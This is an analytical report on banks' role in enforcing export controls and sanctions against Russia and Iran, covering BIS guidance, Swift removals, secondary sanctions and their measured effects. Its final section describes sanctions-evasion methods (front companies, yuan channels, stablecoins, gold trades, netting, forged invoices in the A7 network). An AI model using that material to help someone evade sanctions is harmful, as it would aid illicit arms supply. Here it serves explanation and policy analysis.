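Suppose a bank handles a buyer's payment in January, and in March a review shows that the buyer shares an office with a company on the Entity List, BIS's main list of restricted foreign parties. The January payment probably did not break the rule, because the bank did not yet know about the shared office. If the bank can't find an innocent explanation and handles another payment for the buyer in April, it risks a penalty. The review can only stop later payments, so it would not stop a front company that makes one purchase and disappears.

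BIS recommended that banks screen payments before making them only when the payments are cross-border and likely to relate to exports. The bank should check these against the names and addresses of the most sensitive parties, which include people whom BIS has barred from exporting, military-intelligence agencies of certain countries, and part of the Entity List. That part covers companies tied to Russia's military and some Chinese organisations listed over advanced computing. The bank need only check names it already has, such as the sender and recipient in the payment message. If one matches, it should hold the payment until it establishes that the export is legal.

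Checking that an export is licensed may not be easy for a bank, since BIS does not confirm to outsiders that a licence exists. The bank has to ask its customer for a copy. After a bank files a suspicious activity report, BIS may reply with information that confirms the violation, which turns the bank's suspicion into knowledge. The bank must then make sure that it does not service such exports again, if necessary by closing the account.

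### No public penalty against a bank

According to Paul Weiss' *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance*, the guidance appears to be the first formal sign that BIS might act directly against American and foreign banks. Global Trade Review reported at the time that no enforcement action against a bank under General Prohibition Ten had ever become public, and that still appears to be true as of December 2026.

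BIS completed 53 administrative cases in fiscal 2025 and imposed about $108 million in civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip-design software and hardware to restricted parties in China, accounted for $95 million of this. Penalties in the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000.

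Banks have paid far more under other laws. In October 2026, FinCEN and two other Treasury agencies imposed more than $1.21 billion in penalties on Bank of America for violating money-laundering and sanctions laws, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026). One likely reason is that General Prohibition Ten requires proof of what a bank knew about a particular item, while money-laundering law also punishes a bank for having a poor monitoring system, which is easier to prove.

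The rule can have an effect even without penalties, because a bank may refuse business to avoid becoming the first case. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items* describes one refusal, although it does not give the bank's reasons. Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company, makes parts for machines that produce drinks cans. From March 2023 it sold parts to a Russian factory without the required licences, sending some through a distributor in the United Arab Emirates. It checked the customer against the restricted lists and found no match, but the parts themselves needed a licence for Russia.

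In December 2024 the company's bank declined to process payments linked to the Russian customer. By then the company had made eight shipments over 21 months. It contacted the bank and consulted a lawyer but kept selling. In January 2025 it asked the customer to reissue its orders in the name of a partner. The violations continued until March, and in August 2026 the company agreed to pay $1 million in a case involving parts worth about $265,000.

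The bank's refusal therefore came late and did not end the trade. It was more useful as evidence against the exporter, because BIS treated it as a warning that the exporter should have resolved before shipping anything more.

### What a bank can see

Every export may have a related payment, as Axelrod said, but the bank cannot always tell which payment belongs to which export. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024), in *Using the financial system to enforce export controls*, distinguish between trade finance and plain transfers. When a bank finances a sale, the contract usually names the companies and the goods, so the bank can look for controlled items. When it only transfers money, as in most open-account sales, it generally has no information about the goods and can do little more than screen the recipient.

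The standard Swift payment message that banks used for decades had four lines of 35 characters to explain a payment, and a typical entry might be an invoice number. Newer messages have more room, but a sender can still write only "goods". Even in letters of credit, where banks do examine documents, Hilgenstock and colleagues found that a description of the goods was optional.

Classification codes do not solve this problem, because each system was designed for a different purpose. Customs officers use the Harmonised System, whose six-digit codes identify more than 5,000 product groups. BIS's control list sorts items by what they can do, such as how fast a chip calculates. Banks record a customer's line of business, and a payment may carry a code meaning only that it is for goods. Customs code 8542.31, for processors and controllers, covers both the chip in a washing machine and the main processor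 in a server. Control lists have only recently begun to include customs codes, and the code on an exporter's customs form does not normally reach the bank that moves the money.

An open-account buyer pays after shipment, so even a bank that examined every payment perfectly would often find a violation only after the goods had arrived. Blocking the payment might discourage the exporter's next sale, but it would not recover the chips.

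### Russia's imports and the Bruegel proposal

Hilgenstock and colleagues, writing for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, wanted banks to do more because large quantities of controlled goods were still reaching Russia despite the export controls. They looked at 50 customs codes covering the goods that Russia's arms industry needs most, which Western governments call common high-priority items. These are largely microelectronics and equipment for communications and navigation. Russia imported about $1.08 billion of them a month before the controls of early 2022. Monthly imports fell to $0.59 billion soon afterwards and then recovered to $1.06 billion. Imports for the whole of 2023 were $12.5 billion.

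These figures are values, and Russia has paid large mark-ups on some goods, so the quantities probably fell by more. The controls seem to have raised Russia's costs without cutting off its supply. The routes also changed. In 2021 about half of the goods came directly from the countries that later imposed the controls, including the United States, the EU members and Japan. In 2023 less than 6 percent did, while 56 percent came from mainland China and 19 percent from Hong Kong.

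Companies based in the countries that impose the controls were still responsible for 40 percent of the goods by value, mostly made in factories elsewhere. Ukrainian officials who examined captured or destroyed Russian weapons traced 95 percent of the foreign parts to such companies. Customs officers in Europe or America may never see these goods, but Hilgenstock and colleagues argue that a Western bank must be somewhere in the chain because the companies get paid.

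One proposal is for banks to look for illicit trade in controlled goods as they already look for money laundering. Governments would require information about the goods in cross-border payments, including those sent over Swift, tell banks which risks to prioritize, and apply a stricter test of who owns a company. EU and American sanctions law generally treats a company as a sanctioned person's property at a 50 percent stake, whereas the EU's money-laundering rules take a stake above 25 percent as a sign of ownership. Manufacturers would have to investigate their distributors and drop those that broke the rules. Fines would give banks and manufacturers a reason to comply, as they did for banks in money-laundering cases.

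The main difficulty is that the Western bank may see only the first sale, which can be legal. If an American chipmaker sells to a distributor in Turkey, the payment goes through New York. The distributor can then sell to a Hong Kong trader, and the trader to a Russian company, with local banks handling the payments in lira, dirhams or yuan. Hilgenstock and colleagues accept that following the goods after the initial sale becomes very hard, if not impossible, so they also want to put obligations on manufacturers. The 2023 imports also came in more than a million separate transactions, averaging less than $12,500 each, so no single payment need look unusual.

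Alberto Almaraz, a trade compliance specialist, told Global Trade Review that "bankers are not engineers". A bank clerk who receives a part number still has to work out whether the part needs a licence. A bank with little business in a country might stop serving it, as banks have already done with foreign clients they could not assess. Hilgenstock and colleagues also warn that extra reports could satisfy supervisors without identifying any illicit deals, and that small banks would need help.

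Money laundering enforcement also suggests that liability does not ensure that banks monitor adequately, even after decades of regulation and large penalties. Legal 500 reports that Bank of America based its monitoring on its staffing instead of its risks, probably saving hundreds of millions of dollars. When it lowered the thresholds that trigger an investigation, it expected to have twice as many cases and need about 750 more staff. Checking goods as well as customers would add to these costs.

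### Red flags for aircraft parts

Governments have published patterns for banks to look for, to help them detect unlawful exports. FinCEN (2026) issued an alert in September on how Iran buys American and other Western aircraft and parts. Iranian airlines use front companies in several countries, and the parts often travel through Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. FinCEN asked banks to include the term "FIN-2026-IRANAIR" in their suspicious activity reports so that it can find related reports from different banks.

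One red flag is a recently formed technology, aviation or logistics company that has unclear ownership and little online presence but buys many aircraft parts from Western suppliers. Others are a home address used as a business address, a general trading company new to aviation and based in a free-trade zone, and an order from one country for delivery to a freight company in another. FinCEN stressed that no single red flag is proof on its own.

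Some of these signs are easier for a bank to spot than others. A bank usually knows when its own customer was formed and where its office is. It may not know either fact about the company at the other end of a payment, and it can't see where the parts are going unless someone provides the shipping papers. Parts are also harder to trace than aircraft, which are larger, carry registration marks and appear in public databases. Even so, Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under American sanctions, received at least three Boeing 777s in the summer of 2026, according to U.S. Treasury (2026).

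Ownership is another recurring sign, but the U.S. government now collects less information about it. In August, U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that American companies no longer have to tell FinCEN who ultimately owns or controls them. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already reported. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. Several states are suing to overturn the rule and have asked the court to stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

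Banks can still ask customers who owns them, but the change removes a record that investigators could have used to check the answers and that Congress had meant banks to be able to consult with a customer's consent. The loss matters more when the front company is in Delaware than when it is a trading firm in Dubai with no American registration, where it makes little difference because the firm was never in the database.

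### An invoice for "electronic components"

A bank might be asked to lend to a trading firm that registered in a Dubai free-trade zone six months ago. The firm has sold $200,000 of "electronic components" to a company in Kyrgyzstan, which will pay in 60 days, and it wants $160,000 now against the invoice.

The bank would clearly be financing the goods, but it cannot tell from the invoice whether they are subject to the EAR. American chips are subject to the EAR wherever they were made into components or boxed for resale, while a Chinese chip may not be unless it is going to Russia. The bank also cannot tell whether anyone has broken the export rules, since that depends on the part, the destination, the user and whether there is a licence. The firm's age and the vague description are reasons to look harder, but none of the four strong red flags is present. If the bank lent the money knowing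 nothing more, it would probably not break General Prohibition Ten.

A careful bank would ask for the part numbers, the manufacturer, the transport documents and the name of the final user. If the firm refused, its refusal would be one of the four red flags, and the bank should turn the firm away. If the firm explained that the parts were controllers for a washing-machine factory in Bishkek, the bank could check that the factory existed and ask whether it needed so many controllers. But front companies take care to have convincing false papers. If the firm supplied them, the bank would lend, the chips would go to Russia, and the bank would not be liable.

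The bank sees much less if the firm does not need a loan. After 60 days, the buyer sends $200,000 with a note that reads "INV 0147". The names match nothing on any list, so the payment goes through.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 such deals supply Russia's arms industry. A set of red flags catches 16 of the 20 but also picks out 98 of the 980 honest deals, or 10 percent. The bank then has 114 cases to review, of which about one in seven is illicit. If it refuses all 114, it turns away about six honest deals for each illicit one it stops.

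If each review takes three hours at $100 an hour, the reviews cost $34,200, or about $34 for each of the 1,000 deals. The bank earns about $2,400 on a 60-day advance of $160,000 at 9 percent interest. It might earn a fee of only $40 on a plain transfer, and the reviews would use up most of that. The bank can therefore afford to check the goods closely when it lends, but hardly at all when it only moves the money, and a buyer with cash needs only the transfer.

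## Cutting buyers off from payment systems

Finding out what a payment is for is usually too expensive for a bank that only transfers the money, so few plain transfers make a bank liable for unlawful exports. A government can avoid this problem by cutting off a whole bank, sector or country from the payment channel, because the other banks in the chain then only have to check names. This may leave even a buyer with $500 million in cash, which a ban on loans would not stop, with no way to pay. It also blocks payments by innocent customers of the same bank.

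### Three places to break the chain

Suppose an importer in Moscow owes a trader in Istanbul $1 million for machine tools. The importer banks with VTB, a large Russian state bank, and the trader with a Turkish bank. Before 2022, VTB would have sent an instruction over Swift, and a New York bank would have moved the dollars from VTB's account to the Turkish bank's.

An EU regulation of 1 March 2022 barred Swift, which carries payment instructions between banks, from serving VTB and six other Russian banks from 12 March. Another added Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and two more from 14 June. VTB still has its foreign accounts and can send instructions another way, and an importer that uses VTB can open an account at a Russian bank that Swift still serves. Removing some of a country's banks therefore mostly delays and annoys their customers, though removing nearly all of them leaves customers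 with no alternative.

The United States can restrict a foreign bank's access to dollars. The Treasury can forbid American banks to keep an account for the Russian bank VTB or to process payments that involve it, and in February 2022 it went further and blocked VTB's assets. A New York bank that sees VTB's name on a payment must now freeze the money, even if VTB sent it through another bank's account. This stops nearly all of VTB's dollar business, but importers can still pay in lira or yuan, or use a company that isn't on a sanctions list.

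Because dollar payments pass through New York, American officials also claim authority over the foreigners who make them. Timofeev (2025), in *U.S. Enforcement of Economic Sanctions*, counted 293 civil penalties that the Treasury imposed between 2009 and 2025. Foreign companies paid about 96 percent of the $7.3 billion total. Ten cases made up $5.75 billion of it, nine of them against large banks from the EU, Britain or Switzerland. Other American authorities can add much larger penalties. BNP Paribas, a French bank, paid nearly $9 billion in 2014 over payments for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban parties, according to Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia?* Global banks responded by cutting ties with whole countries.

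If the importer pays in lira, only secondary sanctions can reach the Turkish bank, which could lose its own dollar account for taking the payment. According to Hilgenstock's *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions*, the EU gave itself a similar power in July 2025. It can now forbid Europeans to deal with a foreign bank that frustrates its sanctions on Russia.

Suppose the Turkish bank earns $2 million a year from customers who trade with Russia and $50 million from business that needs dollars. It should drop the Russian trade if it thinks the yearly chance of losing its dollar account is above 4 percent (2 divided by 50). A small bank that earns $2 million from Russia and only $1 million from dollars would keep the Russian trade even if it were certain to lose its dollar account.

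Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank, is a well-known example of the second kind. It kept handling Iranian payments after the United States threatened foreign banks that did so in late 2011, and it lost its access to American banks in 2012. *The intensifying effort to isolate Russia's banks* (Koning, 2024) describes how it then became one of the main channels through which small Chinese refineries pay for Iranian oil. The threat only deters banks with dollar business to lose, which most large banks have.

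### When a payment ban works like a goods ban

Cutting buyers off from payment systems might not reduce trade by much, since they still have money and sellers still want it. In *The Economics of Sanctions*, Itskhoki and Ribakova distinguish sanctions by what they interrupt. Trade sanctions limit what a country buys and sells. Financial sanctions stop it from borrowing against future exports or spending savings it holds abroad. Payment sanctions make it harder for buyers to hand over money they already have.

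A standard formula gives the effect of trade sanctions on a country's real income. Let λ be the share of the country's spending that goes to its own goods, and let ε, the trade elasticity, measure how easily its buyers can replace foreign goods with domestic ones. If trade balances, the country's total gains from trade, as a share of its income, are 1 − λ^(1/ε). When sanctions raise λ, the logarithm of real income falls by 1/ε times the increase in the logarithm of λ.

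If imports fall from 20 percent of spending to 10 percent, λ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and its logarithm rises by about 0.118. The country then loses about 3 percent of its income if ε is 4, a common estimate for trade as a whole, and about 11 percent if ε is 1 because the missing goods are hard to make at home.

The formula uses total imports, regardless of where they come from. If Russian factories replace a German machine with a Chinese one that is as good and costs the same, λ does not change and Russia loses nothing. Russia's import share fell by nearly half just after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but trade was back at its pre-war level within a year, largely through third countries. Itskhoki and Ribakova suspect that the replacements were worse and more expensive, which trade totals do not show.

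Sanctions on a country's imports can have the same effect as sanctions on its exports. The economist Abba Lerner showed in 1936 that a tax on all of a country's imports does the same damage as an equal tax on all its exports, because in the long run a country pays for what it buys with what it sells. This holds only if the measure is permanent and the country has no large savings abroad that the sanctions miss. If buyers expect an import ban to end, they postpone their purchases and foreign currency piles up. That is roughly what happened in 2022, when Russia could buy less but went on selling oil at high prices. It ended the year with a record surplus of $238 billion on its current account, which covers trade and income flows with the rest of the world. The West had frozen Russia's reserves in the hope of a currency crisis, but its export bans worked against this by reducing Russia's need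 for foreign currency.

The effect of payment sanctions depends on the currency market. If the Moscow importer can swap roubles for lira in any amount at the ordinary rate, it pays in lira, which is why payment sanctions have no effect in conventional models. If the few banks still willing to make the swap charge 10 percent, it is as if Russia had put a 10 percent tax on imports. If nobody will make the swap, Russia can buy from Turkey only as much as it sells there, which is close to barter. Complete financial sanctions also lead to barter, and at that point a payment ban, a financing ban and a goods ban are hard to tell apart.

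Itskhoki and Ribakova think that real currency markets differ enough from the conventional model for payment sanctions to hurt, though they call the subject understudied. They add that these sanctions may be much cheaper to enforce, because banks do the checking. But a payment surcharge applies to every purchase alike, so, like the loan ban of 1915, it is more likely to deter a furniture importer than a missile factory that needs a particular chip.

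### Iran, 2012 and 2018

Iran was the first country to lose access to both Swift's payment messaging and dollar payments. On 17 March 2012, the EU had Swift disconnect the sanctioned Iranian banks, which included most of the large ones. The United States was already threatening sanctions against foreign banks that paid Iran's central bank for oil. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) lists a further American order of 30 July 2012 against foreign institutions involved in Iranian energy deals.

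Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012. But the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil that July, so how much of the fall came from the payment measures is unknown. From 2013 the United States came close to forcing Iran into the barter described in the theory. Koning explains that a foreign bank handling payments for Iranian oil had to keep the proceeds in a local account, and Iran could spend them only on goods from the bank's country.

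Swift reconnected the Iranian banks in January 2016, after the nuclear deal with Iran took effect. American banks remained barred from Iranian business, and many large European banks also stayed away because the risk of another American penalty outweighed the benefit of exchanging payment messages with Iranian banks.

The years after 2018 are a better test of how far American sanctions reach, because Europe and the United States disagreed. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored the secondary sanctions. The EU stayed in the deal, so most trade with Iran remained legal for Europeans, and the EU's blocking statute forbade them to comply with the American measures. Hilgenstock writes that European companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the dollar. Swift suspended some Iranian banks in November 2018,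 although no EU rule required it to. INSTEX, a channel that European governments set up for trade with Iran, made almost no difference.

EU exports of goods to Iran fell by more than half between 2017 and 2019, and imports from Iran, mostly oil, fell by about 90%. No European ban on goods can explain these declines. Payment refusals account for only part of them, because the American threats covered shippers, insurers and carmakers as well as banks, and Iran had much less oil money to spend.

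### What the Swift removals did to Russian imports

Jiao and Wei, in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, used Russian customs records of individual shipments to estimate the effect of the 2022 removals. The records for 2016 and 2017 also identify the bank behind each transaction, and in nearly nine out of ten cases a firm used only one bank for its trade with a given country. They assigned each firm to its main bank in 2017, then totaled trade by bank, product, partner country and month from January 2020 to December 2023.

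Researchers could compare, for example, German pumps that arrived in April 2022 for customers of VTB with those that arrived that month for customers of banks still on Swift. An EU ban on selling pumps to Russia would affect both groups, so it should not explain any difference between them.

After the first banks were removed from Swift, exports to their customers fell by 24.0 percent from the EU, 53.1 percent from the United States and 4.59 percent from China, compared with exports to other banks' customers. The American estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. Exports to customers of the three banks removed in June fell by 42.3 percent from the EU but rose by about 9 percent from China.

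These percentages compare firms whose banks lost Swift with firms whose banks kept it, so total EU exports to Russia may have fallen by less than 24 percent because of Swift. Suppose two Russian firms each import 100 pumps a month. The first loses its bank's Swift link and drops to 80, and the second picks up some of its customers and rises to 105. The gap between them is about 24 percent, but Russia's total has fallen only from 200 to 185, or 7.5 percent. Jiao and Wei estimate that the first removal cut imports from the EU by about $3.4 billion a year and the second by about $8.9 billion, assuming that nobody picked up the lost business. Some firms had surely changed banks between 2017 and 2022, though, which mixes the two groups and probably makes the measured gap too small.

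Most of the damage came from firms that stopped importing altogether. The first removal cut the number of firms buying from Western countries by about 12 percent and the second by 29 percent, relative to other banks' customers. Firms that kept buying from the West bought about as much as before. The larger and better-connected importers probably found another bank, though the study does not test this.

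The best evidence that payment restrictions had their own effect comes from goods that were not under EU or American export controls. Jiao and Wei found that imports of these goods from the West fell by about 11 percent after the first removal and 32 percent after the second. Payment restrictions and export controls also strengthened each other. For goods under both EU and American controls, the first removal cut imports from the West by roughly a further quarter. Jiao and Wei suggest that a Western exporter has less reason to fight for a licence if its customer can't pay.

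The goods bans alone shifted trade to non-Western countries, raising Russian imports of the doubly controlled goods from them by about 34 percent. The first Swift removal cut Russian imports from non-Western countries in general by about 8 percent, but the second did not reduce them. Chinese sellers could accept payment in yuan, and the Swift measures reduced imports from China less where yuan invoicing was more common. China's share of Russian imports rose from about 20 percent in 2019 to about 50 percent in 2023.

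Citi, Deutsche Bank and other Western banks had a bigger effect when they chose to leave Russia, which no government had ordered them to do. Western banks had handled about 47 percent of Russian import transactions in 2016, compared with 18 percent for the banks that later lost Swift. After the invasion, imports by the Western banks' former customers fell by 48.8 percent from Western countries and 34.6 percent from China, relative to other firms. But Citi's customers in Moscow were probably often local branches of Western companies, many of which were also leaving, so their departure may explain part of the fall. Comparing imports by product and month does not remove this problem, because two importers of the same pump may have had different owners.

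The measures also came within weeks of each other. The American and European export controls began on 24 and 25 February 2022, the Swift ban took effect on 12 March, and Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Deutsche Bank and Citi announced their exits between 10 and 15 March. Events this close together cannot be separated in monthly data, so Jiao and Wei rely entirely on differences between banks. Egorov, Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, found that the goods the West banned had made up 36 percent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, found a sharp and immediate fall in direct EU exports of embargoed goods, but did not estimate the effect of payment measures. A study that looks only at goods bans may attribute to them some of the effect of the banks' actions. Itskhoki and Ribakova add that in the first weeks, the financial effects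 of sanctions are nearly impossible to separate from the panic over the war itself.

### Executive Order 14114 and the banks of third countries

Fear had kept many non-Western companies out of Russia, but by 2023 it was fading because few had suffered for trading there. On 22 December that year, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which lets the Treasury cut off foreign banks that serve Russia's military-industrial base. The order covers sectors including technology, defence, construction, aerospace and manufacturing. According to the lawyer Mallory, the goods it covers include machine tools, chipmaking equipment, bearings and navigational instruments, along with the common high-priority items.

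A bank risks sanctions under the order whether it acted "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). Under General Prohibition Ten, by contrast, a bank that saw nothing suspicious is usually safe. Because invoices may be false, a Turkish bank can no longer protect itself by reading them, and the surest way to avoid sanctions is to refuse Russian payments in general. The order did not target payments for cars and dishwashers, but a cautious bank might well refuse those too.

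At first the threat covered dealings with about 1,200 listed people and companies. In June 2024 the Treasury extended it to some 4,500, including most of Russia's large banks. Koning pointed out that, except for payments involving farm products or oil, a Chinese or Indian bank then risked losing its dollar account for any dealings with Sberbank, even payments for smartphones. The United States later targeted part of the oil trade by sanctioning Rosneft and Lukoil. These sanctions took effect in November 2025 and also threaten the two companies' trading partners worldwide, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *New sanctions rattle Russia's oil sector and reopen old rifts*.

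Banks reacted to the December order within weeks. In February 2024 Chouzhou Commercial Bank, a regional Chinese lender that many Russian importers had used, told its clients that it would stop handling their payments. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Russian companies' payments through banks in Turkey and elsewhere were delayed and in some cases stopped completely. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia*, the Bank of Russia said in a report on financial stability that pressure on friendly countries was reducing companies' export revenue.

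Koning cites customs figures from the news site The Bell showing that, in the early months of 2024, Russian imports from Turkey were 33.8 percent lower than in 2023 and imports from Kazakhstan were 24.5 percent lower. China's exports to Russia fell by about 16 percent in the year to March 2024, their first fall since mid-2022, but then recovered and ended 2024 about 4 percent higher than in 2023. The threat seems to have disrupted trade with China for some months and trade with Turkey for longer, perhaps because Russia is a much bigger customer for Chinese firms, so they had more reason to look for another way to get paid.

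These figures are weaker evidence than the Swift study because they only compare one year with the one before, with no comparison group of importers unaffected by the order. They also cover all goods, and the order applied to only a minority of them. Governments in Turkey and Kazakhstan were also tightening checks on re-exports. Some of the missing trade may simply have been rerouted. B4Ukraine, a coalition of campaign groups, found that direct Russian imports from China levelled off from 2023 while Chinese exports to Kazakhstan rose steeply, and asked whether the risk of secondary sanctions was the reason.

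The order is still the clearest sign of how far American reach extends. The Chinese and Turkish governments had refused to join the sanctions, and the payments were often in yuan or lira. The United States rarely had to carry out its threat. In November 2025, Hilgenstock counted no enforcement under the order in almost two years, although in January 2025 the Treasury blocked Keremet, a Kyrgyz bank, for helping Promsvyazbank, one of the first seven banks removed from Swift. Of the 976 companies in Timofeev's list of secondary-sanctions targets from February 2022 to January 2025, 23 were listed for financial services and 535 for supplying high-priority goods. Timofeev found no large multinational on the list and took this as a sign that the threat deters them. Small firms accepted the risk, and new ones replaced those that the United States caught.

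### What Russia paid for controlled goods

Trade totals reveal little about the chips and machine tools that the order was meant to stop, so researchers at BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, looked at the prices of such goods. They estimated that prices of Chinese export-controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87 percent on average between 2021 and 2024, while prices of similar goods sold to other countries rose by 9 percent (The Moscow Times, *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*, 2026).

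At an 87 percent higher price, a fixed budget buys about 47 percent fewer goods. Jiao and Wei measured the value of Russia's non-Western imports of controlled goods, so a good part of the 34 percent rise they found was probably mark-up.

The price comparison removes worldwide inflation but doesn't show what caused the rest of the increase. It covers the period from before the invasion to a year after the order, which includes the goods bans, the departure of Western competitors and the payment refusals. A Chinese seller could have raised its price because its bank had become difficult about Russian payments, or because the Russian buyer had no other supplier. Hilgenstock thinks the December 2023 order drove prices up dramatically without stopping the flow of goods, and notes that prices were already high because Russia had to pay layers of intermediaries.

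The order's reach also depends on who makes the goods. According to Hilgenstock's figures, Chinese producers supplied 59.7 percent of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023. Both the goods and the payment for them can bypass Western countries and banks, so the United States can act only by threatening the Chinese firm and its bank. The threat won't deter a bank that, like Kunlun, has no dollar business worth protecting.

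## How financing and payment bans on goods are evaded

A buyer can get around a payment ban by using a bank with no dollar business to protect. It can also pay in the name of another company, so that the banks never see the buyer's name, or pay in a currency that does not clear in New York. It can avoid sending money across the border by shipping gold or by cancelling one debt against another. Most schemes combine these methods, but the buyer still has to get the goods past customs.

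### Paying under another name

Li Fangwei, a trader from the Chinese port of Dalian, sold Iran's missile makers high-strength aluminium, graphite and special steel, according to American prosecutors. The US Treasury put Li's company, LIMMT, on its sanctions list in June 2006. After that, any New York bank that saw the name LIMMT on a dollar payment would stop it.

Li therefore used front companies, firms that exist to hide who is buying or selling. Manhattan's district attorney charged Li in 2009 with using them to slip payments past New York banks, but the payments went on. A federal indictment unsealed in April 2014 alleged more than 165 dollar transactions since 2006, worth about $8.5 million. They averaged about $52,000 each, an unremarkable sum for a trading company. The banks had screened the names on the payments and found no matches.

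Because the fronts used dollars, the US government was able to seize about $6.9 million once investigators had tied them to Li. The money came from correspondent accounts that the fronts' Chinese banks held in the United States. American law allows this even when the customer's own account is in China, and leaves the Chinese bank to recover the money from its customer. Li stayed in China, out of reach of American courts.

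Iran now runs a much larger system of this kind. Exchange houses in Iran control front companies abroad, which open foreign bank accounts in their own names, according to The National Law Review's *FinCEN’s IRGC Alert*. Buyers of Iranian oil pay into these accounts, and a bank handling the transfer sees one trading company paying another. Iran's military can then spend the money abroad without bringing it into Iran. U.S. Treasury officials said in 2024 that the revenue was available for buying drones and other advanced weapons.

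### Small banks, yuan and tokens

A front company needs a bank that won't ask too many questions. The EU began sanctioning such banks outside Russia and Belarus in 2025. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes one clear success, in which two regional Chinese banks stopped all settlements with Russia after the EU listed them. The EU took them off its list in 2026. However, China has thousands of banks, and the two banks' customers needed only one other that was willing to handle their payments.

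Payments in yuan don't pass through New York, because they settle on the books of Chinese banks. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, a 2026 analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that China's system for cross-border yuan payments handles more than $100 billion a day. That is about 5 percent of what CHIPS handles in dollars, but it is more than enough for Russia's purchases of machine tools and semiconductors.

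Stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value in an ordinary currency, let buyers avoid banks for part of a payment. A Russian importer can buy Tether, a token pegged to the dollar, and send it to an agent in Hong Kong within minutes. But a supplier in Shenzhen usually wants yuan in its bank account, so someone has to exchange the tokens for bank money. Tether's issuer can also freeze tokens, and in March 2025 it froze more than $25 million held by Garantex, a Russian exchange under American sanctions. A rouble-pegged token issued by allies of the Russian state avoids that risk, but few people outside trade with Russia want to hold one.

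### Gold and cancelled debts

In 2012 and 2013 Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, held much of the money that Turkey paid for Iranian oil and gas. American sanctions left Iran few lawful ways to spend it outside Turkey. Gold offered a way to move the money's value abroad, because a buyer could pay for it in lira in Istanbul and sell it almost anywhere.

According to American prosecutors, Halkbank moved Iranian money to companies run by Reza Zarrab, a gold trader. The companies bought gold and exported some directly to Iran and much of it to Dubai. Traders there sold the gold, and Zarrab's network used the proceeds to pay Iran's bills abroad, partly in dollars that passed through New York. The trade was easy to notice because Turkey's recorded gold exports to Iran rose from about $50 million in 2011 to about $6.5 billion in 2012.

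Congress responded with penalties, effective July 2013, for anyone selling gold to Iran. Prosecutors said the scheme then switched to invoices for food that nobody had shipped, because the sanctions exempted food and medicine. Zarrab pleaded guilty and testified against a Halkbank deputy general manager, whom a New York jury convicted in January 2018. Prosecutors charged the bank in October 2019 with helping to move about $20 billion of restricted Iranian money, and it pleaded not guilty.

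Netting, which means setting opposing debts against each other, leaves even less to notice. Suppose Russian importers owe Chinese factories 100 million yuan, while Chinese refineries owe Russian oil companies 110 million. Normally, 210 million yuan would pass through banks that handle cross-border payments. With netting, the Russian importers pay the Russian oil companies in roubles, and the Chinese refineries pay the Chinese factories in yuan. Only the remaining 10 million yuan has to cross the border. The other transfers are domestic, so no correspondent bank sees them.

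Offsetting imports against exports requires roughly balanced trade and someone both sides trust to keep the accounts. Trade between Russia and China is close to balanced, with China selling Russia about $115 billion of goods in 2024 and buying about $129 billion. India buys far more from Russia than it sells, so Russian oil companies have been left with rupees they could not easily spend.

In the U.S. Senate's *A7 Investigation Letter* (2026), nine senators complained that the U.S. government had done nothing about Russia's alternative payment systems. They cited an April 2025 Reuters report on "China Track", a netting arrangement between banks that hides Russian trade with China from the West. How much trade it carries is unclear.

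Importers without access to netting can pay roubles to a payment agent in Russia, whose partner company abroad then pays the supplier. Transparency International investigated one Russian agent, Exved, and a partner company, Paysol. According to ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils* (2025), a compliance officer working with Paysol's legal team acknowledged that importers often used the process for restricted goods. The arrangement also serves lawful trade, so a bank that recognised Exved's partner on a payment would still not know what the payment was for.

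### The A7 network

The company A7 uses nearly all of these methods. Promsvyazbank, the Russian state bank closest to the arms industry, and Ilan Shor, a Moldovan oligarch convicted of fraud, set it up in late 2024. The Centre for Information Resilience's *A7 Abroad* (2025) lists Shor as the majority owner, with Promsvyazbank and a Russian state development corporation as co-owners.

Lawfare gives the example of a Russian company that wants electronics from a Chinese supplier but cannot pay directly. The company signs a contract with A7 and pays it in roubles. A7 assigns a foreign company, which the US Treasury calls a sub-agent, to appear as the payer. The sub-agent pays the supplier from its own account abroad, often over Swift. The network then settles with the sub-agent internally, using promissory notes (written promises to pay the holder a fixed sum) or A7A5, a token pegged to the rouble.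 The banks that carry the payment see a company in Dubai or Hong Kong buying goods from China.

When a bank questions a payment, A7 sends it forged papers. The Irish Times' *Forgery scheme backed by Kremlin moved $6.9bn through global banks* (2026), which carries the Financial Times' account of leaked A7 files, reports that one bank queried a payment of 3.6 million yuan (about €447,000) in February 2025. The payment was for 500 night-vision scopes for a Russian client, but A7's staff had already described the goods as toughened glass. They considered calling them shoes instead but kept glass. The bank had done what BIS asks of banks that finance exports, but the forged papers deceived it.

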